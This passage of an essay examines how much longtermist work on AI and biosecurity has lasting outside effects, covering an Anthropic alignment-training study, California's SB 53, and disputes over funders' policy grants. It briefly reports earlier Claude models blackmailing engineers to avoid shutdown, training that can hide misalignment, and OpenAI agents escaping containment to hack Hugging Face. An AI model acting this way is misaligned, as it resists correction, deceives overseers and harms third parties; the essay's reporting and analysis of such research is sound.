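Green-Lowe also placed advocacy one step away from the real task of changing AI companies' incentives, which legislators, regulators and courts can do directly. He placed drafting model laws two steps away and abstract research four. His scale is more informative than a division into two phases, but it measures distance from a goal, while Cotton-Barratt's test depends on who has to be there to do the remaining work.

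A count of advocates would also leave out research that qualifies as Phase 2 work, such as an alignment textbook, and include a lot of relationship-building that doesn't.

### Alignment research inside released models

Two recent cases show how the test works on current AI safety efforts. The classifications here are not Cotton-Barratt's own.

The first comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier versions of its model, Claude, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the model for situations where it could act on its own.

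Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient remedy was training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These worked as well as a set of direct examples 28 times as large, and the improvement was more likely to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

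Most of the experiments were on older models, but Anthropic has since used these methods in training models it sells. Kutasov and colleagues partly credit the methods for better behaviour in Claude models since Claude Opus 4.5.

Unlike the alignment research that Cotton-Barratt put in Phase 1, this work changed a product that people outside the community use. If the community vanished tomorrow, the released models would keep their training and other companies could copy the published methods. The work therefore passes the test if a better-behaved Claude is good for the world, which someone who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race might deny.

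The benefit may also be short-lived, because AI companies often replace their models and someone has to train each new one. Not every such intervention is good, either. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test dilemmas can hide misalignment without removing much of it. That intervention would also outlast the community, and it would make the remaining misalignment harder to find.

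### California's SB 53

The second case is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest AI developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

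These duties would remain if every longtermist disappeared, so SB 53 looks like one of the clearest pieces of Phase 2 work in AI. It is less clear how much good the law does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called its approach "very light-touch". Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard they have to meet. To address opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

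Soon afterwards, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state decided that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thought Newsom should have signed the stricter bill that he vetoed in 2024.

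Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were more positive in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They noted that SB 53 had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and described its aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, the law is partly preparation by a government. Much of its value depends on people who read the disclosures, notice what is missing and write better rules. If longtermists make up a large share of those people, the law would lose some of its value without them.

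### Plans for useful AI tools

Cotton-Barratt has also returned to planning. In a 2025 paper on AI tools for existential security, he and Lizka Vaintrob argued that people worried about existential risk should speed up particular uses of AI. Their examples included better forecasting, tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and systems that detect dangerous pathogens. They discussed methods such as collecting specialised training data and persuading AI companies to devote computing power to these uses. They thought around 30% of people in the field should already be focusing on this.

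The paper is a good example of Phase 1.5, because it proposes a kind of Phase 2 work, compares it with alternatives and invites argument about its merits. Some of its advice, such as getting experience with current AI tools or finding a useful position in the job market, is still Phase 1. The tools themselves would be Phase 2 if outsiders used them.

One commenter preferred a figure closer to 5%, arguing that companies would build most forecasting and negotiation tools anyway because politicians and businesses want them. The commenter therefore thought the community should concentrate on automating its own safety and governance research. This is a problem for the disappearance test, because the tools with the most outside users pass it most easily but are also the ones the market is most likely to supply without help. One of the paper's authors replied that even a small head start could be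 worth having. That is plausible if a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against, but the value of the work then depends on timing, which the test doesn't measure.

### Do companies and governments count?

It would be wrong to credit the longtermist community with everything that Anthropic or the State of California does about AI risk, since neither is a longtermist organisation. Anthropic has commercial reasons to sell a model that doesn't blackmail people, and California's legislators answer to voters.

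But people from the community helped with SB 53. One of its three official sponsors was the Secure AI Project, whose founder, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy and run the Future Fund. Cotton-Barratt thanks him in the post for helpful discussions. The other sponsors were Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the supporters included labour groups and Anthropic. Under Kaufman's rule, work on the bill counts as longtermist Phase 2 work only if people did it for longtermist reasons. The same rule would include an Anthropic researcher who took the job because of existential risk but not a colleague who took it for the salary, and there are no published figures that count people by motive.

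A broader definition of the community doesn't necessarily raise the Phase 2 share. If it includes Anthropic's safety researchers, their work on released models adds to the Phase 2 total. But they would also disappear in Cotton-Barratt's thought experiment, leaving fewer people to train the next model. The community's boundaries are also becoming harder to draw. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Coefficient Giving, a third has joined Anthropic, and a fourth has moved to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

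Phase 2 work probably makes up a larger share of longtermists' work on AI than it did in 2022. Longtermists have helped pass a law that binds the largest AI developers, and at least some alignment research now goes directly into widely used products. The "below 10%" estimate may therefore be out of date for AI, but the newer counts can't replace it because they compare researchers with advocates.

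## What kept people from doing more of it?

Commenters on Cotton-Barratt's post gave conflicting accounts of what held people back. Elika Somani knew many people who wanted to do Phase 2 work, and thought that ideas and money were available, but saw little action. Evan Price had heard from a group doing practical work on AI that it struggled to raise funds. Others blamed the kind of people EA attracts or the careers it rewards.

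### Analysts and drivers

John Halstead blamed temperament, using a scheme from the personality tests people take on work retreats, which sorts them into analytic, driver, affable and expressive types. He had a low opinion of the tests but found them instructive here. Effective altruists, he guessed, are mostly analysts, while people who are exceptionally good at execution, such as Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, are drivers. Analysts tend to distrust drivers, whose plans can be obscure and seem unrealistic, so following one feels like following a guru. Halstead thought it would have been sensible to follow Musk even though he could hardly have explained in advance how he would build the world's most valuable car company.

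That is easy to say in hindsight. Plenty of people with equally obscure plans fail, and Musk's success doesn't help a funder predict which ones will succeed.

Halstead wanted longtermists to support the people they already had who were good at carrying out projects, or to hire some from outside EA and put them to work on valuable projects. He thought EA had done little to reduce the damage from COVID, and that Fast Grants, the economist Tyler Cowen's scheme for funding research quickly, had done far more. He argued that longtermists should help in such crises even if the work is probably not the best thing for the far future, because they would get practice, earn credibility in the relevant fields and find out who is good in an emergency. All three would strengthen the community, so Halstead was recommending Phase 2 work partly because it helps with Phase 1.

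Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this, but wanted teams that combined analysts and executors. EA should therefore also train analysts who work well with executors.

The Forum user weeatquince, who had worked on British policy, suspected that longtermists, and especially their funders, were pushing drivers away. People had told weeatquince not to expand, that Phase 1.5 work (planning for Phase 2) was unhelpful, that more research had to come first, and that any contact with the real world was too risky. If such advice was common, the community's caution partly caused the shortage of drivers. Neither commenter had data on how many drivers EA had attracted or lost.

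### Why students recruited other students

In June 2022, an anonymous Forum post asked whether too many young longtermists were building the movement instead of working on the problems themselves. A student organiser had told the writer that about 50% of her highly engaged longtermist friends her age were doing movement building. A survey of EA leaders had suggested that about 11% of EA's resources should go to building EA and related communities.

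The gap is less alarming than it looks, partly because the 50% figure was probably too high. The writer acknowledged that organisers know other organisers, and one person who replied had spent about four years learning and planning before becoming visible in the community, so such a guess would have missed them. The 50% is also a share of young people, while the other figure is a share of everybody's resources. If students supplied a tenth of longtermists' labour and half of them did movement building, that would be only 5% of the total.

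The post is more useful on why the work appealed to students. Someone with no specialist skills, in a city with no AI safety or biosecurity organisation, can still run a university group. The results are easy to see in the people organisers have introduced to EA. Funders and mentors also offered young organisers budgets and responsibilities that would take years to earn in most other careers. Many students thought research on AI risk was too hard by comparison. But the organiser noticed that friends were moving into direct work as they graduated, so the imbalance may have partly shrunk on its own.

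These incentives explain a surplus of recruiters better than a shortage of Phase 2 work. The writer wanted at least two-thirds of these young people to focus on testing their fit for object-level work, such as alignment research. A student who gave up campus organising to take a course in alignment would still be doing Phase 1 work.

### The dispute over policy grants

Luke Chambers, another commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, reported that funders were interested only in technical or theoretical alignment work. British courts were then hearing cases about the government's use of AI, and their rulings might open such systems to public audit or let them stay secret. Chambers suggested paying experts to give the pro-transparency lawyers free advice. Chambers wrote that raising such ideas at an alignment workshop was like proposing that everyone skydive without parachutes. A favourable ruling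 would have outlasted the community, so this was a real candidate for Phase 2, although it is less clear how much a ruling on government software would help control advanced AI.

The complaint about funders was properly discussed four months later, in relation to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made grants for projects meant to improve the long-run future. The fund was small, but it took applications from people whom larger funders would never have met. EA Funds, which ran it, counted about 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average.

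The Long Term Future Fund said it wanted to support policy analysis and advocacy, but weeatquince (2022) argued in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that it almost never funded attempts to influence policy, especially new ones. The fund's reports showed one such grant, from 2019, and its staff mentioned at least one more. Of the five failed applications weeatquince knew of, one came from someone at an established think tank, three from groups that wanted to start similar organisations, and one from a group planning a mass campaign. Some applicants received strange explanations: the fund saw serious risks but could not say what they were, an anonymous adviser had vetoed the grant, or the project might succeed and then be hard to shut down.

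weeatquince, who had also applied to the fund, called this evidence circumstantial. The public record was incomplete too. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said that nearly all policy applicants asked it not to publish a write-up, so it often referred the good ones to private funders.

But Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, confirmed the main point. She set a "much higher" bar for projects that interact with policymakers than for policy research, and thought she was right to. She could remember three grants in the past year for projects that interact with policymakers, two of them for new projects, while the fund regularly paid for research on AI governance. This is the best evidence in the debate that funding held back practical work, because it comes from the person who set the bar. It doesn't show how much Phase 2 work the fund turned down, since meeting officials can also be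 a way to gain influence for later.

Habryka was more sceptical of policy work than Bergal, though she said he had been the main evaluator for almost none of these applications. Many people had told him it was hard to think clearly inside government. He also thought that trying to "get our guys into government" was uncooperative and bad for the community's thinking. He couldn't name a real policy success for the long-term future. He asked alignment researchers equally hard questions about why they expected to make progress. But he was more hopeful that some of their work would succeed, and less worried that bad alignment research would do harm.

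Bergal listed four ways a policy project could backfire. Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several EA funders, thought these funders exaggerated such dangers, and he replied to each of her points.

| Feared harm | Moss's reply | Bergal's response |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting a harmful policy | So many interests have to accept a policy that bad ideas rarely get through | Agreed that this was very unlikely for most grants |
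| Making an issue partisan | Election campaigns are riskier, and even Carrick Flynn's run for Congress on EA themes had not done this | Agreed that this was very unlikely for most grants |
| Making longtermists look incompetent or unpleasant | Such people make little progress, so they do little damage | They can still get a policymaker's attention and leave a bad impression |
| "Taking up the space" that later groups need | Policymakers already hear from a huge number of groups | Other longtermists may think the space is taken, or feel awkward about competing |

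Moss's first reply also weakens his own case. If competing interests stop most bad policies, they will also stop or dilute many good ones, which reduces a grant's benefit as well as its risk. His evidence on partisanship was incomplete too, because Flynn lost the Democratic primary and never ran against a Republican.

Moss was more persuasive about how funders reached their decisions. In at least three cases he knew of, they had formed an overall impression of the danger without estimating how likely each harm was or comparing it with the possible benefit. They almost never considered the downsides of refusing, for example that someone with worse ideas might speak to a policymaker if a longtermist doesn't. weeatquince added that a refusal can make a project riskier, since without a grant it may go without a good communications person, and that cautious funders miss brief opportunities such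 as the one COVID had created.

Bergal replied that none of the rejected projects she could remember had seemed to have much upside, because what they wanted to ask of policymakers wasn't very good. They also carried some risk, usually because of the particular people or plans involved, but that had not been the deciding factor. The fund didn't have time to quantify the risks of every application, so it concentrated on the unusually promising ones. Moss accepted that potential benefit should be the main test.

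### Was there anything good to ask for?

The dispute therefore depended more on whether anyone had good policies to propose than on how dangerous policy work was. Bergal thought longtermists lacked good concrete requests to make of policymakers about AI, which in Cotton-Barratt's terms meant that Phase 2 work had to wait for Phase 1.5 work.

weeatquince disagreed. In two years of policy work, weeatquince had never run short of low-risk things to advocate on AI, and cited a database of more than 250 policy proposals for reducing existential risk. Other suggestions included making governments cautious about military AI and giving them reasons to hire staff who understood the risks.

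A list of 250 proposals shows that people had ideas for what to ask for, but a funder also needs to know which ones would make a difference. weeatquince conceded that British AI policy had a "very minimal chance" of reducing existential risk from AI, and the two nearly agreed on that point.

Bergal and weeatquince may not have been discussing the same applications. Bergal said that many of the projects she had rejected were about AI, while none of the ones weeatquince knew of focused on it. weeatquince thought that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered pandemics and unknown dangers, but that policy work in Britain could reduce those other risks about six times as easily. On these guesses, policy work on the other risks would be twice as valuable as policy work on AI. A funder who believed that AI was a thousand times more pressing would reach the opposite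 conclusion. weeatquince asked the fund to say so publicly if that was its view.

Two of the fund's managers agreed that the problem was worse for AI. Linch thought longtermists were "much less conceptually confused" about biosecurity policy, and Habryka said far more people agreed on which measures against biological risks would help. A lack of good plans is therefore a fair explanation for the shortage of Phase 2 work on AI in 2022, but a poor explanation for the shortage in biosecurity.

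Funders were also partly responsible for the lack of plans. If they won't support practical people until good plans exist, and tell those people that planning is unhelpful, neither the plans nor the projects will appear. Cotton-Barratt had described this trap, in which planning and action each look pointless without the other. Another commenter, aogara, pointed out that all four managers listed on the fund's website had computer science degrees and none had policy experience. Bergal replied that the page was out of date and that the fund had added a manager who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns.

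Applicants could not count on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, for an independent second opinion. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, broadly agreed with Bergal. EA Funds later acknowledged in *EA Funds organisational update* that it and Open Philanthropy had long shared staff, including the LTFF's chair, and said the two were trying to separate.

### The FTX Future Fund

In the spring of 2022, it seemed that a new funder might make these arguments unnecessary. The Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened that February. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Even the lower figure was almost three times what the LTFF would give in its whole existence. "Maybe FTX will help,"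 weeatquince wrote under Cotton-Barratt's post, and FTX later funded one of the five applicants the LTFF had rejected.

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that funded them. MacAskill also signed the statement. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the team expected to be unable to honour many grants it had already promised.

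The fund lasted nine months, too short a time to show whether plentiful money would produce more Phase 2 work. Its end also shows a risk in Halstead's advice. Longtermists had thought it sensible to follow Bankman-Fried, a bold executor, and people who had planned projects around his money lost that funding.

### What funders pay for now

Around the end of 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote on the Forum that most of its AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocating specific interventions. They attributed this to uncertainty about how large the risks were and what anyone could do about them. More than two years after Cotton-Barratt's post, the largest funder described much the same balance and defended it on much the same grounds as Bergal.

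Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved towards detailed plans, which are Phase 1.5 work. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, sought policies detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. It mainly offered grants for research, training and the general support of existing organisations. Some of the old caution remained, as Coefficient Giving discouraged new organisations with broad aims and wanted applicants to identify how their projects might do harm.

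After the call closed, Coefficient Giving became more active, moving staff towards finding and filling important gaps. In March its chief executive, Berger (2026), promised "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In July it hired Caleb Watney, who had co-founded a Washington think tank, to run its work on American AI policy. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says he is building a team that includes "policy entrepreneurs". Watney wants philanthropy to supply both "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and people to debate them, which would directly address Bergal's complaint.

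The sums have also grown enormously. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for what it has committed:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work, about ten times what the LTFF gave in nine years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. But much of the new money still pays for research. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. In 2022, Cotton-Barratt would probably have classed most of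 this research as Phase 1, unless its results went into widely used products. The biosecurity grants may include more Phase 2 work, but Coefficient Giving does not classify them by phase.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, gave several reasons for closing it, including the arrival of other funders and the better uses its managers had for their time. He also gave a reason that bears on the 2022 dispute, that some of the grants that most excited him, including ones close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time, he had begun to limit what he would consider. So a grantmaker who was keen on a practical project could still hesitate for reasons unrelated to its merits.

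American tax law has a similar effect. Donations to non-profits that can lobby freely are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot give to such groups at all. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe ran, mentioned these rules when explaining why the group had closed for lack of money. The former employee also blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, but admitted that the group had hired too quickly and lost two founding members early. Several people familiar with the funders thought the group's own failings had mattered most. The closure had too many possible causes to show how high the funders' bar was.

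A January 2025 Forum post on why AI Safety Camp struggled to raise money links to Cotton-Barratt's post, but adds little evidence about what held back Phase 2 work. The camp gives people a start in AI safety research, which is mostly Phase 1. The 2025 post suggested that funders disliked the public stances of the camp's leader, but an Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the camp replied that involvement in protests had played no part in the decision. The post does describe how one funder's mistake can spread when other donors see a refusal, assume there was a good reason for it and refuse too.

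The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started in August 2026 and will pay for AI governance as well as technical research. EA Funds expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. This emphasis on tolerating failure is new, but it does not address Bergal's worry about projects that do harm, rather than ones that achieve nothing. The fund will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, which excludes most biosecurity work, the area where longtermists in 2022 had the clearest idea of what to do.

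Both funders now think people are scarcer than money. EA Funds points out that the field has many fellowships and courses for individuals but much less help for anyone starting an organisation, and it hopes small, early grants will persuade more people to try. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Its new Project Tailwind looks for founders, especially among staff at AI companies. This is close to Halstead's 2022 suggestion to bring in executors from outside.
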